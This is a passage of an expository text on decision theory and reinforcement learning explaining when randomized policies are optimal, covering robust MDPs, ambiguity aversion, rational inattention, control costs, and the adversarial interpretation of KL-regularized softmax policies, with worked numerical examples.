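A Markov decision process models decisions over time. In each state the agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. In the robust version, the agent knows only that these transition probabilities lie in an ambiguity set, and it maximizes its worst-case expected total reward. The shape of that set determines whether the best policy is random.

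Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, set out the two main shapes. Write $p_{sa}$ for the transition probabilities after action $a$ in state $s$, and $p_s$ for the whole list of these across the actions in state $s$. The set is (s,a)-rectangular if

$$\mathcal P = \{p : p_{sa}\in\mathcal P_{sa} \text{ for every } s \text{ and } a\},$$

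so that the adversary chooses separately for every state and action. It is s-rectangular if

$$\mathcal P = \{p : p_{s}\in\mathcal P_{s} \text{ for every } s\},$$

so that the adversary still chooses separately for each state, but its choices for different actions in the same state can constrain one another. (The name comes from geometry: two numbers that vary freely in their own intervals fill a rectangle.) With an (s,a)-rectangular set there is always an optimal policy that is deterministic. With an s-rectangular set it can happen that every optimal policy is random.

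For example, a delivery robot earns 100 if it gets through and 0 if it doesn't. It estimates that route A works 70% of the time and route B 60%. Suppose first that either estimate could be too high by up to 40 percentage points, independently of the other. At worst, A is worth 30 and B is worth 20. The adversary can lower both routes to these values at once, so seeing the robot's draw doesn't help it. A robot that takes A with probability $q$ has a worst-case expected payoff of $30q + 20(1-q)$, which is highest when it always takes A.

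Now suppose that the two errors can't add up to more than 40 points. The adversary does the most damage by spending its whole budget on the more likely route, so the worst case is

$$60 + 10q - 40\max(q,\,1-q).$$

| Probability of taking route A | Worst case, errors separate | Worst case, errors share a budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 22.5 | 32.5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 45 |
| 0.75 | 27.5 | 37.5 |
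| 1 | 30 | 30 |

With a shared budget, the robot should toss a fair coin, which raises its guaranteed return from 30 to 45. If its estimates were right, however, the coin lowers its return from 70 to 65. The guarantee holds only if the adversary commits before the draw. If the adversary can see the chosen route first, it spends the whole budget there, and the robot's returns are again those in the middle column.

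In a longer problem the robot's reward also depends on where it goes next. With $v(s')$ for the value of reaching state $s'$, a discount factor $\lambda$ and a reward $r$ for each transition, the value of a state under an s-rectangular set satisfies

$$v(s) = \max_{\pi}\;\min_{p_s\in\mathcal P_s}\;\sum_a \pi(a)\sum_{s'}p_{sas'}\left[r_{sas'} + \lambda v(s')\right].$$

The robot can therefore still work backwards one state at a time, as in an ordinary decision process, but it may have to randomize at each step. Ho and colleagues note that s-rectangular sets built from data usually lead to better policies, because they exclude the case in which every estimate is as wrong as possible at once. If the errors in different states can also constrain one another in arbitrary ways, even finding a given policy's worst case is NP-hard (no known method is fast in general), and the best policy may have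 to depend on the past as well as the present state.

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) use a record of past transitions to build such a set, so that it contains the true parameters with a chosen probability, such as 95%. They then look for the policy with the highest worst case in that set. With at least the chosen probability, the policy does no worse than that worst case. This guarantee no longer holds if the process has changed since the data were collected.

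A link between actions does not always make randomizing worthwhile. If bad weather lowers the robot's chances on both routes by the same amount, both worst cases occur together, and the robot should take A, just as it should take the larger of two bets on green. Goyal and Grand-Clément's *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) studies a larger version, in which a few common factors drive the transition probabilities in many states. If the factors vary independently, there is a deterministic optimal policy, because the worst setting of each factor is the same whichever action the agent takes.

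The agent also doesn't need a draw if it can divide its action, so randomizing is mainly useful when decisions are all-or-nothing. A robot with many small parcels can send half of them down each route, and its worst case is again 45. Delage and colleagues prove this more generally. If the agent can blend its options freely and its measure of risk is convex, meaning that a blend of two options is never riskier than the two are on average, then a random decision never beats the best fixed one. Dividing the action also leaves no draw for an opponent to discover.

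### Keeping to the draw

Even with no opponent, the agent may undo its own hedge. Suppose it can bet on a colour in the red and black urn, toss a coin to choose the colour, or take a sure payment of 45. Reading the table by columns, it values the coin toss at 50 and decides to toss. If the coin lands heads, the agent holds a bet on red, which it values at only 30, so it would rather have the 45. It would like even more to toss again. Kuzmics and colleagues point out that an ambiguity-averse agent could go on like this indefinitely, and might end up with the known option it had set out to beat. An agent that foresees the problem takes the 45 at once and loses the extra 5 that the coin could have given it.

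Economists call this dynamic inconsistency, meaning that the agent makes a plan and later prefers to depart from it, although it has learned nothing unexpected. According to Akita and Nakamura, any agent that likes early randomization is susceptible to it. Such an agent can prefer $f$ to $g$ and $g$ to $h$, yet prefer a coin flip between $g$ and $h$ to $f$. Whichever way the coin lands, the agent then wishes it had $f$. Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey showed, as Saito reports, that a dynamically consistent agent has no preference for randomization. In the urn, this is because an agent that will value its bet at 30 after either heads or tails, and whose valuation before the toss has to agree with these, can't value the toss at more than 30.

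Tossing the coin after the ball is drawn also requires commitment. If the agent sees a red ball before it tosses the coin, it will bet on red however the coin lands, and nobody would offer it a bet on those terms. To randomize late, the agent has to give its instructions before the ball is drawn and let someone else carry them out.

The problem also arises when the probabilities are known. Delage and colleagues give an example in which a manager scores projects by a risk measure that subtracts the expected return and adds a penalty for falling short of it, so lower scores are better. The best plan draws project 1 with probability 81% and project 4 with probability 19%, and scores −0.69. Once the draw is over, project 1 scores −0.52 and project 4 scores 1.13. Project 2, which the plan never uses, scores −0.53, so the manager wants to switch to it after either result. Some people will conclude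 that any measure that leads to this is flawed. Delage and colleagues do not argue against that view, but reply that academics and practitioners routinely use such measures, and that anyone who does so and refuses to randomize may get a worse score than necessary.

They suggest that the manager could commit herself to the draw by having a third party carry it out, signing a contract that penalizes her for departing from it, or announcing the plan publicly to put her reputation at stake. Announcing the plan does no harm against an opponent, because the guarantee already assumes that the opponent knows the probabilities. But she has to keep the result of the draw secret until the opponent has moved.

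An agent could also stick to its plan by continuing to judge the plan as a whole. After heads, it would still count the bet on black that it would have held after tails as part of what it chose, so it would see no reason to change. But its choice would then depend on something that can no longer happen, which many decision theorists consider a mistake.

Commitment seems to matter to people once they have thought about the problem. In some versions of the experiment, Kuzmics and colleagues offered a binding coin flip, with a third party tossing the coin after the balls were drawn. On its own, this option made little difference to how many subjects bet on white, the known colour with the 49% chance. Other subjects first watched two videos, one going through the coin flip by columns and the other by rows. Among these subjects, 35 of the 60 who were not offered the binding flip bet on white,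 compared with 13 of the 56 who were. The videos had told the first group that they could toss an imaginary coin, so one explanation for the gap is that they did not trust themselves to stick to the result. Another is that a coin flip is easier to choose when it is listed as an option.

### Wald's complete class theorem

A maxmin agent that can commit to its draws chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility. Kuzmics (2017) derives this in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty* from a theorem that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1947. (Knightian uncertainty is another name for ambiguity.) Roughly, the theorem is that if no available plan does better than yours in some state without doing worse in another, your plan maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to the states.

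In the example of the robot with the shared error budget, suppose for simplicity that the whole error falls on one route. Each plan then has a pair of expected payoffs, the first for an error on A and the second for an error on B. Always taking A gives (30, 70), and always taking B gives (60, 20). By randomizing, the robot can reach every point on the line between them, and a maxmin robot picks the middle, (45, 45). An expected-utility maximizer that assigns a probability of 0.625 to an error on A expects 0.625 × 30 + 0.375 × 70 = 45 from taking A and 0.625 × 60 + 0.375 × 20 = 45 from taking B. It is therefore indifferent between all the points on the line and might well choose the middle one too.

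The general proof uses the same idea. Because the agent can randomize, the set of payoffs it can reach has no dents or gaps. One can therefore draw a straight line (or a plane, with more than two states) through any point in the set that no other point beats, so that the whole set lies on one side. The slope of the line gives each state a weight of zero or more, and these weights, rescaled to add up to 1, serve as probabilities.

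Without randomization the proof fails. If the robot has a third option, a sure payment of 40, and may not toss a coin, a maxmin robot takes the 40, since the routes are worth only 30 and 20 at worst. No expected-utility maximizer would do this, because it would have to give an error on A a probability of at least 0.75 to reject A, but at most 0.5 to reject B. If the robot may toss a coin and sticks to the result, it chooses (45, 45) over the 40, and the conflict with expected utility disappears.

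The probability that fits the agent's choice depends on the problem, so the result holds for an agent's plan as a whole and not for each decision separately. Suppose an agent faces two decisions about the same ball, which is green with a probability anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7. In the first, it can bet on green to win 100, bet on yellow to win 60, or take a sure 40. In the second, it can bet on either colour to win 100. If it handles the decisions separately, it takes the 40, because the best mixture of bets guarantees an expected payoff of only 37.5, and then tosses a fair coin in the second decision for an expected 50. No single probability fits both choices, because taking the 40 requires a probability of green of at most 0.4, and tossing the coin makes sense only if it is exactly 0.5. An agent that considers both decisions together bets on green in the first and on yellow in the second.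 It then receives 100 whichever colour is drawn, compared with an expected 90 from deciding separately, and needs no coin. An expected-utility maximizer with a probability of 0.5 could make the same choices.

*Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (Greinecker and Kuzmics, 2020) applies the idea to financial markets. Suppose a share pays 100 if a project succeeds, and the chance of success is between 30% and 70%. A maxmin investor who knows the price buys below 30, sells above 70, and does nothing in between. An expected-utility maximizer stays out only if the price exactly equals their own valuation, so a wide range of prices without trade looks like proof of ambiguity aversion. Greinecker and Kuzmics show that this difference disappears if investors have to use limit orders, which fix in advance the prices at which they will buy or sell.

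The unknown price can then do the work of the coin. Suppose that it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, whether or not the project will succeed. An investor who places orders to buy below 50 and sell above 50 buys half the time at an average price of 25, and sells half the time at an average of 75. With $x$ for what the share turns out to pay, the expected profit is

$$\tfrac12(x - 25) + \tfrac12(75 - x) = 25,$$

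and $x$ has dropped out. Buying only below 30 and selling only above 70 gives an expected profit of 21, so the maxmin investor places its orders at 50, as does an expected-utility maximizer who thinks success and failure equally likely. If the price then comes out at 45, the maxmin investor regrets its order, because at worst the share is worth only 30, and it would cancel the purchase if the exchange let it.

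## How costly attention makes choice random

When information is costly, an agent takes whichever action looks best once it has stopped learning, like the employer who judges applicants on an impression. Its choices vary, without any deliberate randomizing, because what it learns varies.

### Choosing what to learn

Suppose a mechanic has to replace one of two parts in a broken machine, and each is equally likely to be the faulty one. Replacing the faulty part is worth 1 and replacing the other is worth 0. The mechanic can run tests first, but they take time.

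Matějka and McKay split such a decision into two stages. The agent begins by picking an information strategy, which sets how likely each possible signal is in each state. It then sees the signal, updates its beliefs, and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. It may pick any strategy it likes, so it can examine one aspect of the problem closely and ignore the rest. The only constraint is the price, $\kappa$ per unit of information, where the amount of information is the expected fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs. One motivation for this measure is that an agent that learns by asking yes-or-no questions, at a fixed cost per question, pays roughly in proportion to the entropy it removes. (Logarithms in this section are natural, so settling the mechanic's question for certain takes $\log 2$, or about 0.693 units.)

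There are infinitely many possible signals, but the agent needs at most one for each action. Suppose two test results would both lead the mechanic to replace part 1. A cruder test that merged them would lead to the same repairs and require less attention. Each signal in an optimal strategy therefore amounts to a recommended action, and we can describe the whole strategy by $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$.

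Let $g(s)$ be the prior probability of state $s$, let $u(a,s)$ be the payoff, and let

$$\bar\pi(a) = \sum_s g(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

be how often the agent takes action $a$ overall. The agent then maximizes

$$\sum_s g(s)\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left[u(a,s) - \kappa\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\bar\pi(a)}\right].$$

The logarithm is the information cost. It is zero when the agent acts the same way in every state, because that requires no knowledge of the state. Its average grows as the agent's behaviour depends more on the state.

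At the optimum, the agent can't gain by moving a little probability from one action to another within a state. The bracket must therefore have the same value, say $\mu(s)$, for every action that the agent uses. (Changing $\pi(a \mid s)$ also changes $\bar\pi(a)$, but the extra terms cancel.) Solving for $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives $\bar\pi(a)\,e^{(u(a,s)-\mu(s))/\kappa}$, and since the probabilities must add up to 1,

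$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\bar\pi(a)\,e^{u(a,s)/\kappa}}{\sum_b \bar\pi(b)\,e^{u(b,s)/\kappa}}.$$

This is the generalized logit formula. The inverse temperature is $\beta = 1/\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the price of information, and the base policy is how often the agent chooses each action overall.

Matějka and McKay say that the result depends on the entropy-based cost, but it doesn't require a constant cost per unit of information. If the agent has a fixed capacity for information instead, the same formula holds with the value of a little extra capacity in place of $\kappa$. When the stakes rise, an agent with a constant unit cost acquires more information, while an agent already using its full fixed capacity can't. With a constant unit cost, doubling every payoff has the same effect on the agent's choices as halving $\kappa$.

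### The mechanic's choice

The mechanic's problem is symmetrical, so each part gets replaced half the time overall, and the weights $\bar\pi$ cancel. The probability of replacing the right part is

$$q = \frac{e^{1/\kappa}}{1+e^{1/\kappa}}.$$

A slightly better test that raises $q$ by a small amount raises the expected payoff by the same amount and the information cost by $\kappa\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ times that amount. This multiplier is zero at $q = 0.5$ and grows without limit as $q$ approaches 1, so the mechanic always does best to learn something but stop short of certainty.

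| Price of information | Chance of the right repair | Spent on information | Net value | Net value of finding out for certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.111 | 0.620 | 0.307 |
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 0.164 | 0.717 | 0.653 |
| 0.25 | 98.2% | 0.151 | 0.831 | 0.827 |

Guessing requires no information and is worth 0.5. At a price of 1, a mechanic would do worse by insisting on certainty than by guessing. Total spending on information isn't a good guide to accuracy, because the mechanic spends less at a price of 0.25 than at 0.5 but learns nearly twice as much.

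Suppose the price is 0.5 and the test points to part 1. The mechanic now believes with probability 0.881 that part 1 is at fault, so replacing it is worth 0.881 and replacing part 2 is worth 0.119. The money for the test is already spent, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Tossing a coin to choose between the parts would be worth 0.5, which is 0.381 less than replacing part 1. The mechanic therefore strictly prefers replacing part 1 and would pay to avoid the coin toss.

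The preference is strict in general, for the same reason that the agent needs only one signal per action. If the mechanic were indifferent between the two parts after the signal for part 1, he could do just as well by always replacing part 2, so he would have no reason to pay for a test that tells the signals apart.

Planning to toss a coin when a test is inconclusive also wastes information. Suppose a test identifies the fault half the time, and the mechanic tosses a coin when it shows nothing. The mechanic is right 75% of the time, and the test requires 0.347 units of information. A test that always points to one part, and is right 75% of the time, leads to the same repairs with the same probabilities but requires only 0.131 units. Woodford (2008), in *Inattention as a Source of Randomized Discrete Adjustment*, proves this for a firm deciding whether to review its prices. The firm can replace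 any signal followed by a random decision with a yes-or-no signal that it always obeys, so that any remaining randomness comes from the signal. The replacement is never worse, and it is strictly better unless the original signal was uninformative or the firm wasn't really randomizing.

The mechanic, like the employer, seems to follow a stochastic policy to someone who knows which part is faulty but doesn't see the test result. For the same fault, the mechanic replaces the right part 88.1% of the time and the wrong one 11.9%, so the choice has an entropy of about 0.53 bits. Woodford attributes this kind of randomness to the difficulty of telling situations apart. Psychologists have documented this difficulty since the nineteenth century in people who judge the same two stimuli differently on different occasions.

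A mechanic who ignores the machine and tosses a fair coin also replaces each part half the time, so a list of repairs alone can't distinguish this mechanic from the one who tests the machine. We can tell them apart only by comparing the repairs with the faults. The coin is right half the time whichever part is broken, while the tests are right 88.1% of the time. As in Raiffa's argument, a fair coin's chance of success is one half under any prior, but this guarantee doesn't help the mechanic who tests the machine, who already has a definite prior.

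### Where the prior enters

In the formula, the prior affects choices only through the overall frequencies $\bar\pi$. When the agent has no advance information that distinguishes the actions, these frequencies are equal and the formula reduces to the ordinary logit. Otherwise the agent has to find them, by maximizing

$$\sum_s g(s)\,\kappa\log\sum_a \bar\pi(a)\,e^{u(a,s)/\kappa}.$$

We can compute the answer by guessing the overall frequencies, using the logit formula to find the choice probabilities in each state, averaging these over the prior to get new frequencies, and repeating until they settle. Suppose the mechanic knows that part 1 is at fault 70% of the time, and the price is still 0.5. Starting from an even split, the frequency of replacing part 1 rises to 65%, then 71%, and eventually settles at 76%. The mechanic is now right 96.0% of the time when part 1 is at fault, but only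 69.7% of the time when part 2 is.

But whichever part a test points to, the probability that this part is at fault is still 0.881. The prior changes how often each recommendation comes up, while the price and the payoffs determine how sure the mechanic needs to be before acting. So if the prior probability that part 1 is at fault is at least 0.881, the mechanic is already sure enough, runs no tests, and always replaces part 1. Costly attention can therefore make choice deterministic, and the agent then errs whenever the unlikely state occurs.

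Because choice probabilities depend on the prior, the rational inattention model also avoids an old objection to the ordinary logit. Suppose you are equally likely to take a train or a red bus, and the bus company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. The ordinary logit with equal weights gives each of the three a probability of one third, so adding the blue bus makes you less likely to take the train. A rationally inattentive traveller who knows that the buses are identical treats them as one option and still takes the train half the time.

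In Matějka and McKay's version where the buses may differ, each bus is equally likely to be fast (worth 1) or slow (worth 0), and the train is worth 0.5 for certain. At an attention cost of 0.4, the traveller ignores the train altogether once the correlation between the buses' speeds falls below about −0.3. Just below that point, there is still a 17% chance that both buses are slow and the train is best, but finding out which bus is faster is more useful than finding out whether either beats the train.

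A new option can even make an old one more popular. Suppose state 1 has a probability of 75%, the price is 0.5, and the agent can take a sure 0.5 or a bet that pays 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. The agent learns nothing and takes the sure payment. Now add a third option that pays 5 in state 1 and −5 in state 2. The stakes are now high enough that the agent finds out the state, and when it learns that it is state 2, it takes the original bet. It therefore chooses that bet about a quarter of the time. This can't happen in a random utility model, the standard account in which a person adds random noise to the value of each option and picks the highest total, because an extra option in such a model can only take choices away from the others.

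### Paying for control

The mechanic lacks information. A chess player can see the whole board, so nothing about the position is hidden, but still can't work out the best move in the time available. Economists describe this second problem with control costs. In the version that Costain, Nakov and Rodari (2021), in *Control costs, rational inattention, and retail price dynamics*, set out, the agent has enough information to calculate the best action, but the calculation takes effort. In each state it maximizes

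$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,u(a,s) - \kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \eta),$$

where the benchmark $\eta$ gives the probabilities with which it would act if it made no effort. The solution is the softmax policy with $\eta$ as its base policy. Mattsson and Weibull (2000) had earlier identified a disutility of effort that leads to the logit formula.

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, give a reason for measuring effort as a KL divergence. They start from the cost of narrowing a set of possibilities to a subset that has probability $p$. They require that this cost depend only on $p$, that it be higher for smaller $p$, and that narrowing the set in two steps cost as much as doing it in one. The only cost function that meets these requirements is $-\frac{1}{\beta}\log p$. Picking out a possibility with a prior probability of one quarter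 therefore costs twice as much as picking out one with a probability of one half. They compare this to a gas molecule in a box, where the work needed to push the molecule into a fraction $p$ of the volume is also proportional to $-\log p$.

Ortega and Braun describe a decision as the transformation of prior choice probabilities into final ones. The agent trades the expected utility of the final probabilities against the cost of the transformation. This trade-off has the form of what physicists call free energy. The constant $\beta$, the inverse temperature of the softmax policy, represents the agent's resources. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) gives a more concrete picture, in which the agent must send its decision through a channel of limited capacity to the actuator, the part that carries out the action.

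An agent that solved this problem deliberately would have to know the payoff of every action, which it lacks the resources to find out. It could try to weigh the effort of thinking against the benefit, but that would also take thought, and so on without end. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) concludes that no agent can fully work out what resources its own deliberation requires. Ortega and Lee therefore assume that the agent doesn't try. It sets out to maximize plain expected utility and runs out of resources partway. It looks as if it had traded utility against information only to an outside observer.

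A simple search procedure produces the softmax policy exactly. The agent draws a candidate action from its base policy and looks up its payoff $u$. It accepts the candidate with probability $e^{\beta(u-u^*)}$, where $u^*$ is the highest payoff available, and otherwise draws again. With two actions worth 1 and 0, an even base policy, and $\beta = 2$, the agent always accepts the better action and accepts the worse one with probability $e^{-2}$, or 13.5%. It chooses the better action 88.1% of the time and looks at 1.76 candidates on average.

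The procedure is more useful when the list of actions is long. Suppose 1% of the actions are worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, with a uniform base policy and $\beta = 10$. The agent then finds a good action 99.6% of the time, and on average it looks at about 100 candidates rather than all of them, whether the list has a thousand actions or a million. This depends on knowing what a good payoff looks like, since the agent needs $u^*$ to decide when to stop.

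The final draw is random here, so repeating the search in the same state can lead to a different action. Ortega and colleagues point out that always taking the most probable action would break the constraint the policy is meant to respect. The agent has only one accepted candidate, not a list of probabilities, and identifying the most probable action would take more searching than its resources allow.

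### How the two costs differ

According to VoxEU's *Errors as a source of macroeconomic frictions*, rational inattention concerns obtaining information, while control costs concern using it to choose. The inattentive agent spends effort learning the state, then acts on its signal without further randomness. The control-cost agent may know the state perfectly but spends effort moving its behaviour away from the benchmark.

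In a symmetrical problem nobody can tell them apart by their choices. With a price of 0.5 and an even benchmark, a control-cost agent takes the right action 88.1% of the time and has a net value of 0.717, just like the mechanic. A change in the prior can separate them. If the benchmark stays even, the control-cost agent behaves the same way in each state however likely that state is, while the inattentive agent shifts its attention towards the likelier one:

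| Prior probability of state 1 | Inattentive agent: right in state 1 | Inattentive agent: right in state 2 | Control-cost agent: right in either state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| 70% | 96.0% | 69.7% | 88.1% |
| 90% | 100% | 0% | 88.1% |

This test works only if the benchmark is fixed. Costain and colleagues, building on Matějka and McKay, show that rational inattention is mathematically equivalent to a control-cost problem in which the agent also chooses the best benchmark, and that this benchmark is the agent's overall frequency of each action. A control-cost agent whose habits gradually adjusted to match its average behaviour would therefore come to choose as an inattentive agent does. The result carries over to repeated decisions. In *Rational Inattention Dynamics*, Steiner, Stewart and Matějka (2016) find that an agent that repeatedly acquires costly information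 about a changing state follows a logit rule biased towards a default that doesn't depend on the current state. They use this bias to explain why people stick with the status quo and react late to change.

Neither cost implies a preference for randomizing. By the time the inattentive agent acts, it strictly prefers a single action. The control-cost agent's objective does peak at a mixed policy. In the two-action example, choosing the right action 88.1% of the time is worth 0.717, choosing it always is worth 0.653, and tossing a fair coin is worth 0.5. But the agent avoids always being right only because of the effort. If a friend offered to carry out the best action for it, with no effort on its part, it would accept and get 1. The mechanic would likewise accept a perfect diagnosis that took no effort. A maxmin agent, by contrast, still wants to toss its coin when thinking takes no effort,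 as long as the probabilities remain unknown.

This conclusion assumes that the KL term represents a real cost. Ortega and Lee show that the same term can also represent an imaginary adversary, in which case the agent randomizes its choices to protect itself.

### When the options are also unclear

The mechanic knows what each action does and is unsure only about the state, but people are often unsure about both. Someone buying health insurance may not know what each plan covers or which health problems they will have. Engh (2025), in *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics*, argues that the standard cost doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of uncertainty, because it measures only how much the final recommendation reveals.

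Suppose there are two health insurance plans, labelled 1 and 2. One has high coverage, which suits you if your health risk is high, and the other has low coverage, which suits you if your risk is low. You don't know which is which. A perfect adviser tells you which plan suits you, and either answer is equally likely beforehand. The recommendation therefore contains $\log 2$ of information whether or not you already know your risk. On the standard measure, having to find out your own risk adds nothing to the cost of attention.

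Engh charges for two separate tasks. The agent filters the options it comes across, so that it ends up with some kinds more often than it meets them, and it sorts them, so that each kind goes with the state it suits. Sorting costs $\kappa$ per unit and filtering costs $\eta\kappa$, where $\eta$ is now a number between 0 and 1. With $\phi(x)$ for the agent's exposure to options of kind $x$, such as their share of the places on a comparison website, the choice rule becomes

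$$\pi(x \mid s) = \frac{\phi(x)^{\eta}\,\bar\pi(x)^{1-\eta}\,e^{u(x,s)/\kappa}}{\sum_y \phi(y)^{\eta}\,\bar\pi(y)^{1-\eta}\,e^{u(y,s)/\kappa}}.$$

At $\eta = 0$ this is Matějka and McKay's formula. At $\eta = 1$ the agent's frequencies drop out and the base policy is what the agent comes across, as in a control-cost model with a fixed benchmark. In the insurance example, the attention cost of perfect matching is $\eta\kappa\log 2$ if you know your health risk and $\kappa\log 2$ if you don't. With $\kappa = \eta = 0.5$, these costs are 0.173 and 0.347.

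If the two levels of coverage are equally common and the two levels of risk equally likely, the best policy without perfect matching is the same as the mechanic's. When the price of attention is 0.5, the buyer gets the right coverage 88.1% of the time, whatever the value of $\eta$. High and low coverage are each right half the time, so the buyer gains nothing from filtering and spends attention only on sorting.

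Filtering matters when one kind of option is better in every state. In Matějka and McKay's model the agent never takes an option that it knows to be worse in every state. In Engh's, it sometimes ends up with one whenever filtering has a cost, because it can't be certain what lies behind the label. If a good plan is always worth 1 more than a bad one, the odds of ending up with the good plan are

$$\frac{\phi(\text{good})}{\phi(\text{bad})}\,e^{1/(\eta\kappa)}.$$

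With equal exposure and $\kappa = 0.5$, buyers end up with the bad plan 11.9% of the time when $\eta = 1$ and 1.8% of the time when $\eta = 0.5$. If bad plans take up nine places out of ten, these rates rise to 55% and 14%, respectively. These buyers don't want the bad plan, and they aren't hedging. Engh advises whoever runs the website to show a kind of plan more often if people choose it more often than they come across it. This rule requires no estimate of what the plans are worth to buyers.

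## Why both explanations lead to the same softmax policy

At a price of 0.5 per unit of information, the mechanic makes the right repair 88.1% of the time and spends 0.164 on tests, for a net value of 0.717. Suppose a second agent knows which part is faulty and can think without effort, but worries that someone will tamper with its payoffs. If the tampering obeys a certain limit, this agent also chooses the right repair with probability 88.1%, and the tampering can reduce its average payoff to 0.717 at worst. Both agents solve the same optimization problem, and a few lines of algebra turn one description into the other.

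### From a penalty to an adversary

The softmax policy maximizes expected reward minus a KL penalty:

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) - \frac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

As a function of the policy, the penalty has the shape of a bowl, with its lowest point at the base policy. One can rebuild a bowl from the flat planes that touch it from below, because at every point the bowl is exactly as high as the highest of these planes. The convex dual of a function records where its planes lie. For the KL penalty, this gives

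$$\frac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \max_{\Delta}\left\{\sum_a \pi(a)\,\Delta(a) - \frac1\beta\left[\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,e^{\beta\Delta(a)} - 1\right]\right\}.$$

Each plane corresponds to a list $\Delta$ with one number per action. To find the highest plane at a given policy, set the derivative with respect to each $\Delta(a)$ to zero. The result is $\pi(a) = \pi_0(a)\,e^{\beta\Delta(a)}$, or

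$$\Delta(a) = \frac1\beta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

With these values the first sum equals the penalty, and the square bracket is zero because the policy's probabilities add up to 1.

The agent's objective subtracts the penalty, and subtracting a maximum turns it into a minimum. The agent's problem is therefore

$$\max_\pi\,\min_\Delta\left\{\sum_a \pi(a)\,[r(a) - \Delta(a)] + \frac1\beta\left[\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,e^{\beta\Delta(a)} - 1\right]\right\}.$$

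This is a game. The agent chooses a policy, and an imaginary adversary then lowers the reward for each action by $\Delta(a)$, or raises it if $\Delta(a)$ is negative. The adversary wants the total to be small, but the second term makes large cuts exponentially expensive. Ortega and Lee proved this equivalence as their main theorem. (Their penalty lacks the factor $1/\beta$, which shifts all the cuts by the same amount and leaves the best policy unchanged.)

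The adversary's best reply lowers the reward for actions that the agent takes more often than the base policy does, and raises it for actions that the agent takes less often. The further the agent moves from the base policy, the more the adversary can reduce its expected reward.

### The robust set and its guarantee

At the best reply the adversary's penalty is exactly zero. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, use this fact to replace the penalty with a limit. The adversary may now choose, free of charge, any changes that satisfy

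$$\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,e^{\beta\Delta(a)} \le 1.$$

The reward functions $r' = r - \Delta$ that it can reach in this way form the robust set. For every one of them,

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r'(a) \;\ge\; \sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) - \frac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

So the value of the penalized objective is also a guarantee about ordinary expected reward. A short proof uses the fact that the logarithm is concave:

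$$\beta\sum_a \pi(a)\Delta(a) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{\beta\Delta(a)}}{\pi(a)} \le \log\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,e^{\beta\Delta(a)} \le 0.$$

The adversary therefore can't take more than $\mathrm{KL}/\beta$ from the agent on average. The proof works for any policy, and the softmax policy has the highest guarantee.

In this form the agent follows the maxmin rule, with a set of reward functions in place of a set of probability distributions. Its opponent knows the agent's probabilities but doesn't see which action the agent draws, so a mixture can do better than any single action.

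### A worked example

Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate the robust set with two actions. If A has a reward of 1.1, B has a reward of 0.8, the base policy gives them equal probability, and $\beta = 1$, then the odds in favour of A are $e^{0.3}$, or about 1.35 to 1. The softmax policy therefore chooses A 57.4% of the time and B 42.6%.

The adversary lowers A's reward by $\log(0.574/0.5) = 0.139$ and raises B's by 0.161. Both rewards are then 0.961, which is also the agent's guarantee. The general formula for this number is

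$$V = \frac1\beta\log\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,e^{\beta r(a)}.$$

Here are the guarantees for some other policies, with the same adversary and with the weaker one that corresponds to $\beta = 10$:

| Probability of taking A | Expected reward if the estimates are right | Guarantee at β = 1 | Guarantee at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.107 | 0.731 |
| 0.5 | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| 0.574 | 0.972 | 0.961 | 0.971 |
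| 0.75 | 1.025 | 0.894 | 1.012 |
| 0.953 | 1.086 | 0.583 | 1.036 |
| 1 | 1.100 | 0.407 | 1.031 |

At $\beta = 1$, always taking A guarantees only 0.407, less than half as much as the softmax policy. But an even split guarantees 0.95, so nearly all of the protection comes from using more than one action, and the exact softmax probabilities add only 0.011. If the estimates are right, the softmax policy yields 0.128 less than always taking A.

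At $\beta = 10$, the softmax policy chooses A 95.3% of the time, and the adversary equalizes both rewards at 1.036. Always choosing A now guarantees 1.031. Choosing B the other 4.7% of the time therefore raises the worst-case reward by about 0.005, but lowers the expected reward by 0.014 if the estimates are right.

Ortega and Lee prove that the adversary must make the two rewards equal whenever both sides play their best. If B were still worse than A after the adversary's changes, the agent would stop taking B. The adversary could then raise B's reward without giving the agent anything. Raising it far enough would make B the better action, which contradicts the assumption that B is worse. This indifference condition is a general property of mixed-strategy equilibria in game theory.

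Indifference also means that the agent has no reason to randomize once the adversary's changes are final. Both rewards are then 0.961, so always taking A yields as much as the mixture. Randomizing helps because the adversary adapts to the agent's policy. If the agent always took A, the adversary would push A's reward down towards 0.407.

If the adversary could act after the agent's action was drawn, it could cut that action's reward by almost $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. The softmax policy would then yield 0.279, while always taking A would still yield 0.407.

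### What the set leaves out

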